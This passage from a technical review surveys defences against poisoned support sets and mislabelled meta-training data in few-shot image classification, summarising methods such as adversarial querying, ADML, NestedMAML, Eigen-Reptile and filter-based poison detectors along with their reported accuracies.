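Here $L_Q$ and $L_S$ are the errors on the queries and the support set, and $R_Q$ and $R_S$ are the corresponding errors on adversarially altered copies. In practice, a few gradient steps from $\theta$ approximate the inner minimisation. Adversarial querying is the extreme case in which $\gamma_{\text{in}}$ is zero and $\gamma_{\text{out}}$ is so large that only the altered queries count.

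Using the robustness term only in the outer loop ($\gamma_{\text{in}}=0$) made the network nearly as robust as using it in both loops, at every attack strength up to 10 levels out of 255. The following figures are for 5-way 1-shot miniImageNet, with changes of at most 2 levels.

| Training | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MAML | 43.6 | 3.2 |
| Robust outer loop | 40.9 | 22.9 |
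| Robust outer loop, adversarial fine-tuning at test time | 39.6 | 23.5 |
| Adversarial querying | 29.6 | 24.9 |

Keeping some weight on clean queries therefore raises clean accuracy by 11 points and lowers robust accuracy by two. Wang, Xu and colleagues argue that the outer loop produces robust features, which ordinary fine-tuning largely preserves. But they, too, attacked only the queries. A poisoned image enters through the inner loop, so their finding that the inner loop needs no protection may not hold for poisoning.

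If robustness lies mostly in the features, meta-training may also be unnecessary. Goldblum and colleagues had found that meta-training was needed. With R2-D2, an encoder given ordinary adversarial training reached only 25.3% robust accuracy, compared with 31.5% for adversarial querying. Two 2022 studies with larger networks found otherwise. In one of them, *Improving Adversarially Robust Few-shot Image Classification with Generalizable Representations*, Dong, Wang and colleagues gave a 12-layer encoder ordinary adversarial training on the 64 training classes and then classified queries by the nearest prototype. On 5-shot miniImageNet, this gave 60.7% clean and 47.4% robust accuracy, compared with 64.5% and 30.8% for adversarial querying.

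The other study found a much smaller difference. In *Adversarially Robust Few-shot Learning through Simple Transfer*, Subramanya and Pirsiavash fitted a linear classifier to a similar encoder and got 35.3% robust accuracy, compared with the 35.6% they measured for adversarial querying. Moving each prototype towards the most similar training classes raised this to 38.8%. Adversarial training on the few-shot examples themselves did not help.

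Ordinary adversarial training of the encoder thus does about as well as the more complicated methods, at least on larger networks. It uses no support sets, so any protection it gives against poisoning must come from the encoder.

### Training on altered support sets

An older method comes closer to the support problem. Yin, Tang and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Meta-Learning*, proposed ADML, a variant of MAML that adapts the network to two support sets separately, one clean ($S$) and one perturbed ($\tilde S$):

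$$\theta_{\text{clean}}=\theta-\alpha\nabla_\theta L_{S}(\theta),\qquad \theta_{\text{pert}}=\theta-\alpha\nabla_\theta L_{\tilde S}(\theta)$$

ADML then tests the network adapted to clean examples on perturbed queries, and the network adapted to perturbed examples on clean queries. It adjusts $\theta$ to reduce both errors. The second test is a version of the poisoned support set problem.

Unlike later studies of adversarial querying, Yin and colleagues also tested on perturbed support sets. The table shows percentage accuracy on clean queries in 5-way 5-shot miniImageNet. The "simple mixture" uses clean and perturbed images together in both loops of MAML.

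| Share of support images perturbed | 0% | 40% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAML | 61.5 | 56.7 | 41.5 |
| MAML with a simple mixture | 57.1 | 54.1 | 43.2 |
| ADML | 59.4 | 58.1 | 58.1 |

ADML loses hardly any accuracy even when the whole support set is perturbed. The simple mixture does much worse, so crossing clean and perturbed data seems to matter.

The attack in this test was very weak, though. Yin and colleagues made each perturbation in a single step using a fixed, separately trained network, and did not take into account the learning rule or the other images. Perturbing 40% of the support set, or ten of 25 images, lowered MAML's accuracy by about five points. When MetaAttacker altered ten images, MAML's accuracy fell to between 16% and 23%.

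The perturbations also seem to have acted more like a change of image style than like poison. After learning from a fully perturbed support set, MAML did better on perturbed queries (45.5%) than on clean ones (41.5%), apparently because it had adapted to the pattern that the attack leaves on every image. ADML was trained on perturbations from the same fixed network that generated the test perturbations, so it may have become insensitive to that particular pattern.

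A stronger attack on the queries gives this suspicion some support. ADML labelled 57.0% of perturbed queries correctly in the original test, but only 18.5% when Goldblum and colleagues reimplemented it and used their 20-step attack. Their version also had lower clean accuracy (47.7%), which accounts for part of the difference. ADML's good result on perturbed support sets may also not hold under a stronger attack.

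The most direct positive evidence comes from Oldewage and colleagues' 2021 work on adversarial support poisoning. They proposed a form of adversarial training and reported that it significantly improves robustness against both poisoned support sets and altered queries. The abstract gives no figures, and their 2022 study of the same attack does not test the defence.

When Agarwal and colleagues meta-trained on worst-case support sets, only the training classes became robust. The same failure need not occur with faint perturbations, which are a narrower threat, but a defence that works only on the training classes is useless in few-shot learning.

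A limited search of work from 2025 and 2026 found no test of an adversarially trained encoder against a poisoned support set. *ANROT-HELANet* (2025) builds on the work of Goldblum and of Dong, and generates altered images before training. *Provably Robust Adaptation for Language-Empowered Foundation Models* (2025) treats support poisoning as a critical weakness but pursues provable guarantees instead.

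### What a smoother encoder can and cannot limit

There is still a good theoretical reason to expect some protection. Adversarial training favours features that change little when the pixels change a little. Suppose that no change within the limit $\epsilon$ can move an image's embedding by more than $r$, and that the encoder stays frozen. If the attacker alters $m$ of the $K$ images in every class, each prototype moves by at most $mr/K$. Let a query lie at distance $D_1$ from its own prototype and $D_2$ from the nearest other one. In the worst case, its own prototype moves away and the other moves closer, so the prediction is safe if

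$$D_2-D_1>\frac{2mr}{K}$$

An attack on the query instead moves its embedding by up to $r$, and the prediction is safe if $D_2-D_1>2r$. The condition for a support-set attack is the same if the attacker alters the whole set, and easier to meet if the attacker alters only part of it. In a prototypical network, an encoder with a small enough $r$ therefore protects against both attacks, even without training on poisoned support sets.

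This argument requires a limit on $r$, which adversarial training doesn't provide. Adversarial training only lowers the error under the attacks found on the training classes. The robust accuracies of around 30% show that, for many queries in new classes, a faint change still moves the embedding far enough to cross a boundary. Subramanya and Pirsiavash trained one encoder with a method that computes a guaranteed range for the network's outputs, but applied it only to altered queries.

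The argument is also weaker for MAML, because its inner loop updates the encoder using the poisoned images. Freezing every layer except the last avoids this. In one test by Goldblum and colleagues, freezing these layers also helped against altered queries, raising robust accuracy from 23.1% to 25.2% and clean accuracy from 33.5% to 40.1%.

A smooth encoder does not protect against wrong labels. If someone labels a fox photograph "jackal", its pixels don't change, so its embedding stays among the foxes. Suppose the jackal and fox centres are 10 units apart and a faint alteration moves an embedding by at most $r = 1$ unit. Altering all five jackal photographs then moves the jackal prototype by at most 1 unit, but replacing two of them with foxes moves it by about 4. The encoder can't prevent this by embedding foxes and jackals close together, because it has to keep them apart to classify them.

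The same holds for replaced images. A deer photograph is not within $\epsilon$ of the jackal photograph it replaces, so the limit $r$ doesn't apply. Feature collision becomes harder if the attacker may make only faint changes, because the embedding of the poisoned fox image must move all the way to the wolf's. It remains possible if the attacker may change the image visibly, as in the tests on CLIP and DINOv2.

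Adversarial training could even make wrong labels more harmful, because a less accurate encoder leaves more queries close to a decision boundary. It certainly reduces clean accuracy substantially on small networks. In prototypical networks, adversarial querying lowered clean accuracy by 18 points. Randomly mislabelling two of the five support images in every class lowered accuracy by slightly less in the 2022 benchmark of label noise. The loss from adversarial training affects every task, including those with a clean support set.

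## What if the tasks used for meta-training are contaminated too?

Most defences for support sets assume that the network was meta-trained on clean data. TraNFS, for example, learns to reproduce the mean of the correctly labelled examples. If a third of the meta-training images had wrong labels, that mean would include mislabelled images that the network is supposed to learn to exclude.

In MAML, the damage enters through the outer loop, which improves the shared initial weights $\theta$ after each batch of $M$ practice tasks:

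$$\theta \leftarrow \theta-\frac{\eta}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} g_i,\qquad g_i=\nabla_\theta L_{Q_i}(\theta_i')$$

Here $\theta_i'$ are the weights adapted to task $i$'s support set, $L_{Q_i}$ is the error on its queries, and $\eta$ is the step size. A wrong support label spoils $\theta_i'$, but if the query labels are correct, the gradient still trains the network towards the right answers. Deliberately adding wrong support labels can therefore be useful training. With a wrong query label, the gradient favours initial weights that lead the network to call a fox a jackal, and every later task starts from those weights. A whole task can also be unrelated to the intended ones. Training on house numbers, even with perfect labels, pulls $\theta$ towards features that are of little use for telling animals apart.

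In *BatMan-CLR*, Galjaard, Birke and colleagues (2026) measured how wrong labels affect four-layer networks. They randomly moved 30% or 60% of the meta-training images in each class to other classes, then tested on clean 5-way 5-shot tasks. On miniImageNet, the accuracy of a version of MAML without second derivatives fell from 52.2% to 37.1% with 30% of the images moved and to 28.2% with 60% moved, not far above the 20% expected by chance.

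Repetition is a likelier cause of this collapse than the majority limit. The same mislabelled images come back in many practice tasks, always under the same wrong label, and a network that trains for long enough can memorise them. The majority limit does not explain the collapse because even with 60% errors, 40% of the images in a class are correct, while each of the other 63 classes contributes only about 1%.

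### Weighting tasks by their agreement with clean ones

One remedy is to give each practice task a weight and learn the weights along with the network. Killamsetty, Li and colleagues (2020), in *A Nested Bi-level Optimization Framework for Robust Few Shot Learning*, do this with NestedMAML, also known as RW-MAML. It needs a separate collection of clean validation tasks that resemble the final test. Let $v$ be the average gradient of the query error on these tasks, after adaptation to their support sets. In its simplest form, the method alternates two updates:

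$$w_i \leftarrow w_i+\frac{\eta\gamma}{M}\,g_i\cdot v,\qquad \theta\leftarrow\theta-\frac{\eta}{M}\sum_i w_i\,g_i$$

The step size for the weights is $\gamma$. A task's weight rises if its gradient points the same way as the clean gradient, because learning from that task then also reduces the error on the clean tasks. The weight falls if the two gradients point in opposite directions. The full version adds a second-derivative term. To handle wrong labels, the method gives each query image its own weight instead of using one weight per task.

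Killamsetty and colleagues mixed house-number tasks into the miniImageNet meta-training tasks and, in a separate test, flipped some of the miniImageNet labels. The table shows accuracy (%) on clean 5-way 5-shot tasks. The last column is for MAML trained without the house-number tasks or mislabelled images.

| Contamination of meta-training | MAML | NestedMAML | MAML without the bad data |
|---|---|---|---|
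| 30% foreign tasks | 58.9 | 60.8 | 61.9 |
| 60% foreign tasks | 58.7 | 60.5 | 61.3 |
| 90% foreign tasks | 49.9 | 57.9 | 57.8 |
| 20% flipped labels | 59.2 | 59.6 | 61.2 |
| 30% flipped labels | 57.6 | 58.2 | 60.3 |
| 50% flipped labels | 53.5 | 55.6 | 59.1 |

Foreign tasks do little harm until they make up most of the training, and then the weights undo nearly all of the harm. NestedMAML is less effective against flipped labels, closing only about a fifth of the gap when 20% or 30% of labels are flipped, and 38% of it when half are. This may be partly because the weights apply only to queries, so wrong support labels keep their full effect. The method also sorts the images into 200 clusters and gives each cluster a single weight. That works well for house numbers, which look nothing like animals, but a mislabelled fox may share a cluster with correctly labelled ones. *Meta-Learning with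 Heterogeneous Tasks* (2024) argues more generally that reweighting can reduce but not eliminate the effect of corrupted tasks.

The clean tasks are the hardest part to obtain. Killamsetty and colleagues conclude that a validation collection 1% the size of the training collection is enough, and it was enough in 5-shot tests with 30% foreign tasks. But in 3-shot tests, NestedMAML scored 54.9% with 200 validation tasks and 55.1% with 1,000, slightly less than plain MAML's 55.4%. With 2,000, it scored 57.1%. Someone with 2,000 clean tasks could also train on them directly, but the experiments do not include that comparison.

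### Following the main direction of the inner loop

Eigen-Reptile, which Chen, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Meta-learning with Sampling Noise and Label Noise via Eigen-Reptile*, proposed, needs no clean data. It modifies Reptile, a simpler relative of MAML that has no query set. Reptile takes $n$ gradient steps on a task, which lead through the weights $w_1,\dots,w_n$, and then moves the initial weights part of the way to the end point:

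$$\theta\leftarrow\theta+\beta\,(w_n-\theta)$$

The difference $w_n-\theta$ is the sum of all the inner steps, so a step taken on mislabelled images counts in full. Eigen-Reptile instead looks for the line along which the points $w_1,\dots,w_n$ are most spread out. With $e$ for the unit vector along this line and $\zeta$ for its share of the total spread, the update is

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta+\beta\,\zeta\,\big[(w_n-w_1)\cdot e\big]\,e$$

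Movement perpendicular to $e$ is discarded. Finding $e$ directly would require a matrix with a row and a column for every weight in the network, but a matrix with one row and one column per inner step gives the same answer. Chen and colleagues take only seven inner steps.

They prove that random noise of equal strength in all directions leaves $e$ unchanged. But a batch of mislabelled images can push the weights firmly in one direction. Suppose six of the seven steps move one unit in the right direction and one moves three units sideways. Reptile's update is then 27° off course, whichever step is bad. Eigen-Reptile's is 20° off if the bad step comes last, but 42° off if it comes fourth, because a jump in the middle splits the points into two groups and the main direction runs from one group to the other. Averaging over many tasks will cancel some of this error, but Eigen-Reptile's update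 is not always more accurate than Reptile's.

For heavy noise, Chen and colleagues add a filter that trains two models on random parts of the task's data and discards examples on which the models' average error is high. The table gives accuracy (%) on 5-way 1-shot miniImageNet, with wrong labels only in meta-training.

| Wrong labels | Reptile | Eigen-Reptile | Eigen-Reptile with filter |
|---|---|---|---|
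| None | 47.6 | 47.9 | 47.3 |
| 20%, random | 43.5 | 45.0 | 45.5 |
| 50%, random | 23.3 | 27.2 | 28.7 |
| 50%, always to the same wrong class | 42.0 | 42.3 | 43.7 |

Chen and colleagues report a 22.93% improvement on corrupted data, but this is a relative gain, from 23.3% to 28.7% accuracy, and both figures are close to guessing. They also stopped training early. With half the labels wrong, Reptile's accuracy fell to 20% if it trained for 20,000 iterations or more, which is consistent with the network slowly memorising the errors.

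Patterned errors in the meta-training tasks did far less harm than random ones, the opposite of what happens in a support set. Chen and colleagues suggest that a consistent pattern leaves more for the network to learn. If a folder mixes jackals and foxes, the network can still learn to tell both from otters, and the test classes are new anyway. In a support set, the same mixture shifts the boundary between jackals and foxes, which is the one the classifier needs.

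### Relying less on the labels

Galjaard and colleagues tested Eigen-Reptile independently, without clean data to decide when to stop training, and found that it was often not the most robust method. They also propose a remedy that makes little use of the labels. For each practice task, it picks one image per class and makes two randomly altered copies, for example by cropping the image or changing its colours. The network learns to place the two copies close together and far from the copies of other images. Two copies of one image belong to the same class even if its label is wrong. The table compares this remedy with ordinary meta-training on 5-way 5-shot miniImageNet (accuracy in %).

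| Method | Ordinary, 0% wrong | Ordinary, 30% | Ordinary, 60% | Copies, 0% | Copies, 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAML without second derivatives | 52.2 | 37.1 | 28.2 | 50.4 | 50.4 |
| iMAML, another approximation of MAML | 53.9 | 45.5 | 20.0 | 50.9 | 50.5 |
| Reptile | 54.2 | 27.8 | 24.6 | 53.2 | 52.1 |
| Eigen-Reptile | 58.7 | 44.8 | 24.8 | 51.5 | 51.5 |

Eigen-Reptile's accuracy is 17 points higher than Reptile's when 30% of the labels are wrong, but the two are level when 60% are wrong. On CIFAR-FS, another collection of small photographs, they were within a point of each other at every noise level. Wrong labels hardly affect training on copies, because it uses labels only to choose images from different folders. When the labels are correct, training on copies loses one to seven points of accuracy.

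A network trained this way is still vulnerable to a bad support set. On CIFAR-FS, mislabelling one of the five support images in each class lowered its accuracy by about six points, and mislabelling two lowered it by about 19.

### What pooling many small tasks makes possible

For one simple family of tasks, Kong, Somani and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Meta-learning for Mixed Linear Regression with Small Batches*, prove how much contamination meta-training can tolerate. Each task is a linear regression with $d$ unknown coefficients:

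$$y=\beta^\top x+\text{noise}$$

The inputs $x$ are standard Gaussian vectors, and each task's coefficient vector $\beta$ is one of $k$ unknown vectors $w_1,\dots,w_k$, so there are $k$ types of task. The rarest type makes up a share $p_{\min}$ of all tasks. An adversary inspects the whole collection of tasks, picks a fraction of them and replaces all their examples with arbitrary ones.

A single task with fewer than $d$ examples is hopeless on its own, because infinitely many coefficient vectors fit it equally well. Many such tasks together reveal what they share. Averaged over all examples of all tasks,

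$$\mathbb{E}[y^2xx^\top]=c\,I+2\sum_{\ell=1}^{k}p_\ell\,w_\ell w_\ell^\top$$

where $p_\ell$ is the share of type $\ell$ and $c$ is a constant. The first term is the same in every direction, so the directions that stand out are those of the $k$ types, and even tasks with one example each help to find them. The algorithm has three steps, each with its own batch of tasks:

1. It estimates the subspace spanned by $w_1,\dots,w_k$, after filtering out examples that are suspiciously large within it. A second filter puts back some of the good examples that the first one removed.
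2. It makes a rough estimate of $\beta$ for each task in a batch of somewhat larger tasks, projects the estimates onto the subspace and sorts them into $k$ clusters. Noise in the other $d-k$ directions no longer matters.
3. It assigns many more small tasks to these clusters and fits one regression to all the data in each cluster.

The table lists the theorem's conditions for each step when the types are well separated compared with the spread of the labels $y$. It omits constants and most logarithmic factors. Here $t$ is the number of examples per task, and $m$ is a whole number that the user chooses.

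| Step | Examples per task | Number of tasks | Share that may be corrupt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Subspace | 1 or more | $dk^4/(p_{\min}^2t)+k^5/p_{\min}^4$ | $p_{\min}^2/k^2$ |
| 2. Clusters | $m/p_{\min}^{2/m}$ | $(km)^{\Theta(m)}/p_{\min}$ | $p_{\min}$ |
| 3. Refinement | $\log(kn/\delta)$, for $n$ tasks | $d/(t\,p_{\min}\varepsilon^2)$ | $p_{\min}\varepsilon/\log(1/\varepsilon)$ |

Under these conditions, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every estimated $w_\ell$ is within $\varepsilon s_\ell$ of its true value, where $s_\ell$ is the standard deviation of that type's noise. The algorithm also estimates each noise variance to a relative error of $\varepsilon/\sqrt{t}$, and each share $p_\ell$ to within $\varepsilon\sqrt{t/d}\,p_\ell$ plus the corrupt fraction. Here $t$ and the corrupt fraction are those of the third batch. Learning a new task then takes only about $\log k$ clean examples,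 enough to tell which of the $k$ types it is.

A larger $m$ allows smaller tasks in the second step but requires more of them. If $m$ is about $\log k$, tasks with about $\log k$ examples are enough, but the number of tasks required grows like $k^{\log k}$. An earlier algorithm needed about $\sqrt{k}$ examples per task, and a few outliers could make its predictions arbitrarily bad.

The tolerated fractions are small because the adversary can target a single type of task. If a type makes up a tenth of the tasks, corrupting 1% of all tasks can corrupt a tenth of that type. The first step has the strictest limit, on the order of one task in 10,000 when there are ten equally common types. Kong and colleagues prove that no method can do better at this step under the same weak assumptions about the data.

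However, the theorem's guarantee depends on how many tasks are corrupted, not how many examples. If a labeller gets one example wrong in every task, every task counts as corrupted and the guarantee no longer applies. This case is much closer to the experiments with wrong labels than to those with foreign tasks.

### When the small set is the trusted one

In a related problem, the roles are reversed. A large training set has many wrong labels, and a small clean set guides the training by setting a weight for each example. Zhang, Holtz and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Meta-Learning with Noisy Labels*, analysed how these weights develop. For two classes labelled $+1$ and $-1$, let $u$ be the network's output for an example minus its label. To a close approximation, the weight of training example $i$ changes by

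$$w_i\leftarrow w_i+b\,u_i\sum_{j\,\in\,\text{trusted}}K(x_i,x_j)\,u_j$$

and then stays between 0 and 1. The constant $b$ sets the speed, and $K$ measures how similarly the network treats two inputs. Like NestedMAML, the rule compares the gradient of a doubtful example with the gradients of trusted ones.

Zhang and colleagues prove that a very wide network goes through three phases if $K$ is positive within a class and negative between classes. First, the weights of correct examples rise to 1 and those of mislabelled examples fall to 0. The weights then stay there while the network learns the trusted set. In the third phase, the network has learned that set, so every $u_j$ is close to zero, the signal disappears, and mislabelled examples can regain weight. Consistent with this, the accuracy of an established method of this kind peaked at 85.6% and ended at 74.5% on CIFAR-10 with half the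 labels wrong and 2,000 trusted images.

Zhang and colleagues tested only clean trusted sets, but their formula indicates what a dirty one would do. Suppose that a share $q$ of the trusted labels are wrong, that $K$ has the same size for every pair, and that the network's output for each image is a distance $r$ from its true label. The correct trusted examples contribute $(1-q)r$ to the sum, and the wrong ones contribute $q(2-r)$ with the opposite sign. The force that holds down the weights of mislabelled training examples is therefore proportional to

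$$(1-q)\,r-q\,(2-r)=r-2q$$

Training starts at $r=1$, so the filter works at first if fewer than half the trusted labels are wrong. As the network improves, $r$ shrinks. The force then fades to zero if the trusted set is clean, but if some trusted labels are wrong, it changes sign when $r$ reaches $2q$, after which mislabelled examples gain weight and correct ones lose it. For 2,000 trusted images with 1% errors, this happens only when training is nearly finished. For a support set of five with one wrong label, it happens at $r=0.4$, well before the network has learned the task.

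Stopping early would help, but it is hard to know when to stop without clean data. Zhang and colleagues also propose a rule that compares embeddings and labels directly, leaving out the errors $u$. Its signal does not fade as the network learns, and it reached 87.0% in the same CIFAR-10 test. In the simplified two-class case, wrong trusted labels would multiply this signal by $1-2q$, which weakens it but does not reverse it as long as most of the trusted labels are correct.

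## Can a poisoned support set be detected before it is used?

Weighting methods build a classifier from whatever support set they receive. A detector first labels the set as clean or poisoned, so the user can replace a suspect set or have someone check it. Detection could help even when an attacker has altered every image in a class.

The simplest way to detect poisoned images is to have a person look through them. In *META-SIFT*, Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022) gave 48 professional annotators 1,000 labelled images each from CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten everyday classes. In each batch, one of 16 attacks had poisoned 10% of the images. The annotators caught about 92% of the wrong labels, but fewer than 14% of the images with altered pixels and a correct label. They also flagged 9% of the clean images, so they did little better than chance at detecting altered pixels.

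The result for wrong labels is better than might be expected from Liang and colleagues' puzzle, but it is easier to tell a ship from a horse than a jackal from a fox. False alarms are also a problem in small sets. If annotators wrongly flag 9% of clean images, and these errors are independent, they will flag at least one image in about nine out of ten clean sets of 25.

### Poisoned images that agree with each other

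*Towards A Conceptually Simple Defensive Approach for Few-shot classifiers* (Tan, Chong and colleagues, 2021) presents an automatic detector for alterations too faint to see and tests it on an attack against a single class. In the wildlife task, the attacker would alter all five jackal photographs so that the classifier no longer recognises jackals, whichever other animals are in the task.

To make the poison work in any task, the attacker keeps the five target photographs fixed but draws new competing classes, support images for them and queries at every step of the optimisation. MetaAttacker, by contrast, tailors its poison to the other images in one support set. Tan and colleagues' attacker has white-box access to the classifier and uses one of two methods. PGD changes each pixel by at most 12 levels out of 255, while CW-SGD has no such limit but penalises the total size of the change.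 With either method, the altered images remained highly effective in new tasks, but adding the same patterns to new photographs of the class worked less well.

Poisoned images pass a leave-one-out check more easily than clean ones. The check is to build the classifier with four of the five jackal images and see whether it labels the fifth correctly. With prototypical networks on miniImageNet, the classifier labelled 67.9% of held-out images correctly when the class was clean and 99.9% when PGD had altered it. The attack pushes all five embeddings in much the same direction, so they end up close together in the wrong place.

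### Filtering and testing again

Tan and colleagues' detector relies on faint patterns being fragile. It examines one class at a time:

1. Pick one of the class's $K$ support images at random as an auxiliary query $q$. The other $K-1$ images form the auxiliary support set $A$.
2. Build the classifier with $A$ and record its scores for $q$, one for each class in the task.
3. Pass the images in $A$ through a filter $r$ that removes fine detail, rebuild the classifier, and score $q$ again. The query itself stays unfiltered.
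4. Add up the absolute differences between the two sets of scores, and flag the class if the total exceeds a threshold $T$.

With $h(A,q)$ for the list of scores, the total is

$$U=\|h(r(A),q)-h(A,q)\|_1$$

Filtering should change little in a clean class, but in a poisoned class it should move the embeddings of the images in $A$ back towards their true positions, while $q$ stays where the attacker put it.

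The best filter was an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it. Training it only to reproduce pixels worked badly, so Tan and colleagues also trained it to preserve the image's embedding. This training needs only clean images from the meta-training classes, but each encoder needs a separate autoencoder because embeddings differ between encoders. The other filters were median filtering (replacing each pixel with the median of a small neighbourhood), total-variation smoothing, bit reduction (rounding pixels to fewer brightness levels) and random noise.

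### A five-example case

Tan and colleagues also tried a leave-one-out score, which holds out each image in turn and counts wrong labels after filtering:

$$U'=\frac{\text{number of held-out images with a wrong label}}{K}$$

Suppose again that embeddings lie on a line, with jackals at 0 and the wolf prototype at 10. An attacker moves all five jackal photographs to 14. Real jackals at 0 are now closer to the wolf prototype, so the classifier labels them as wolves. Without filtering, each held-out photograph lies on the prototype of the other four and keeps its label. If the filter moves those four back to 0, the held-out photograph is 14 units from the jackal prototype and only 4 from the wolf prototype, so the classifier labels it as a wolf. This happens for all five photographs, so $U'=1$. A clean class with four jackals at 0 and an unusual one at 7 has $U'=0.2$, because only the unusual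 one is misclassified.

Counting wrong labels can fail to detect an attack in the other direction. With the five photographs at −20, real jackals are still closer to the wolves. But after filtering, a held-out photograph is 20 units from the jackals and 30 from the wolves, so it keeps its label and $U'=0$. The score $U$ does rise, because filtering increases the squared distance to the jackal prototype from 0 to 400.

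### How well the detector worked

Tan and colleagues tested three classifiers on 5-way 5-shot tasks from miniImageNet and CUB, a dataset of bird photographs. The classifiers were a prototypical network, RelationNet, which uses a learned module to compare a query with each class, and a cross-attention network, which emphasises the corresponding parts of the query and support images before comparing them. They made 50 sets of poisoned images for each of 10 miniImageNet classes and 25 bird species.

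The table gives AUROC for the score $U$ on miniImageNet under the strongest version of each attack. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned class scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. Each cell lists PGD first and CW-SGD second.

| Filter | RelationNet | Prototypical network | Cross-attention network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 0.999 / 0.979 | 0.999 / 0.973 | 0.999 / 0.999 |
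| Median filter | 0.998 / 0.936 | 0.998 / 0.945 | 0.995 / 0.963 |
| Total-variation smoothing | 0.813 / 0.520 | 0.999 / 0.960 | 0.938 / 0.983 |
| Bit reduction | 0.415 / 0.297 | 0.357 / 0.422 | 0.938 / 0.999 |
| Random noise | 0.765 / 0.455 | 0.998 / 0.902 | 0.657 / 0.007 |

On the bird photographs, the autoencoder's AUROC was between 0.942 and 0.999. It also did well against weaker attacks, including changes of only 3 levels per pixel. The median filter did almost as well and needs no training, but bit reduction was reliable only with the cross-attention network.

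Two general-purpose outlier detectors were less dependable. ODIN flags an input when the classifier's highest class probability is low, after a small adjustment that makes normal and unusual inputs easier to tell apart. Isolation Forest splits the data at random and flags points that are isolated after only a few splits. Each worked in some tests and failed in others, even though Tan and colleagues tuned Isolation Forest on examples of the attacks.

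The leave-one-out score was much less reliable than $U$. With the autoencoder, its AUROC ranged from 0.326 to 0.998. With the median filter and prototypical networks, its AUROC was 0.000 under PGD, meaning poisoned classes almost always had fewer wrong labels than clean ones. The filter probably left enough of the adversarial pattern for the poisoned images to still receive the same label. Reversing the rule would catch nearly all the poisoned classes, but it would also flag clean classes whose images are very similar, such as five photographs of the same jackal.

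### Choosing a threshold

A high AUROC does not guarantee that a usable threshold exists. In *Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning* (2026), which studies models that predict the results of an agent's actions, a detector with an AUROC of 0.864 caught only 40% of the poisoned data at a false-alarm rate of 6%. Tan and colleagues report no hit rate at a fixed false-alarm rate.

The natural way to set a threshold is to score many clean classes and choose a level that few exceed. This is difficult with the leave-one-out score, which can take only six values when a class has five images. With prototypical networks on miniImageNet, about a third of clean held-out images get a wrong label even without filtering. If these errors were independent, rejecting classes with three or more errors would remove 19% of clean classes, and rejecting those with four or more would remove 4%. The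 score $U$ varies continuously, so its threshold can be set more finely. But a false-alarm rate of 5% per class means that 23% of clean five-way tasks contain at least one false alarm.

Both scores require at least two images per class, since one must serve as the query. They cannot protect a one-shot learner.

The calibration data should be clean, because some detectors fail badly when it isn't. Zeng and colleagues tested a detector that learns from 100 trusted images and normally catches 99.95% of poisoned ones. When one of the 100 was poisoned, it caught only 3%. A threshold set at the 95th percentile of scores from several hundred classes should be less fragile, because one bad class barely changes it.

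### The price of a false alarm

Suppose one support set in 1,000 is poisoned, and a detector flags 95% of poisoned sets and 5% of clean ones. Among 100,000 sets, it flags 95 poisoned sets and 4,995 clean ones, or about 53 clean sets for each poisoned one. Rejecting every flagged set is therefore worthwhile only if using a poisoned set does more than about 53 times as much harm as losing a clean one. If one set in ten is poisoned, the detector flags about one clean set for every two poisoned ones.

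The harm done by rejecting a clean set or accepting a poisoned one differs greatly between applications. A wildlife survey that rejects its jackal images can usually find five more, and because the score applies to one class, it can keep the other four folders. For a rare disease, the five images may be all there are. Accepting a poisoned jackal set can spoil the results for every jackal photographed afterwards. When good examples are hard to replace, having a person check a flagged set or reducing the weight of suspect images makes more sense than rejecting the set. Automatic rejection also makes it easy for an attacker to disrupt the survey by supplying images that set off the detector.

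### Partial poisoning, wrong labels and unusual pictures

Tan and colleagues tested the cross-attention network and the autoencoder with only one of the five images altered. Detection was less accurate but still worked reasonably well, and the attack did less damage.

The line example shows two reasons for the weaker signal. If the altered photograph is at 14 and the other four are at 0, the altered one has a one in five chance of becoming the query, in which case filtering the four clean images changes nothing. Otherwise, the altered image shifts the auxiliary prototype by 3.5 units, and filtering changes the squared distance by 12.25, compared with 196 when all five images are poisoned. Averaging over all five splits, as Tan and colleagues suggest, stops the result from depending on which image is chosen as the query, but does not strengthen the signal.

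They did not test wrong labels, and the score $U$ is unlikely to detect them. An ordinary fox photograph in the jackal folder contains no faint pattern for the filter to remove, so its embedding hardly changes. The same is true of a folder of five deer, and of the genuine but badly chosen photographs that Agarwal and colleagues found. The leave-one-out score can flag a single fox among four jackals, but it can also flag a jackal pup with an unusual embedding.

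Detectors of wrong labels in larger datasets also confuse errors with rare but correct examples. *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* (2025) proposes adjusting the underlying model's probabilities to match how often it is right. The adjustment takes only a few dozen examples, some of which may be mislabelled, but a 5-way 5-shot support set contains just 25.

The autoencoder could also raise false alarms on unfamiliar kinds of image if it reconstructs them badly. *AutoDetect* (2025), which uses an autoencoder to find poisoned images of military and civilian vehicles, provides some encouraging evidence. Training the autoencoder on the vehicle images themselves gave no better detection than training it on a general photograph collection, though medical scans would be a harder test.

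### Newer detectors

Recent detectors are mostly designed for large training sets. Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, use a small group of examples that an expert has confirmed as clean or poisoned. With $g_j=1$ for a confirmed poison, $g_j=0$ for a confirmed clean image and $s_{ij}$ for the cosine similarity between images $i$ and $j$, the score of an unchecked image is

$$\hat g_i=\frac{\sum_j \exp(\tau s_{ij})\,g_j}{\sum_j \exp(\tau s_{ij})}$$

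The constant $\tau$ determines how much the closest examples dominate. SAGE removes an image if its score is at least 0.5. In tests of three attacks that use no trigger, 500 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images were poisoned. Given 20 confirmed clean images and two confirmed poisons, SAGE found at least 480 of the 500 on average. It wrongly removed about 1% or less of the clean images, but because clean images far outnumbered poisoned ones, these made up 35% to 51% of everything it removed.

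An expert who can verify 22 images could check nearly all of a 25-image support set and discard the poisoned ones. SAGE would be more useful to someone who receives many support sets from the same source and can reuse confirmed poisons from earlier sets, though Han and colleagues did not test this.

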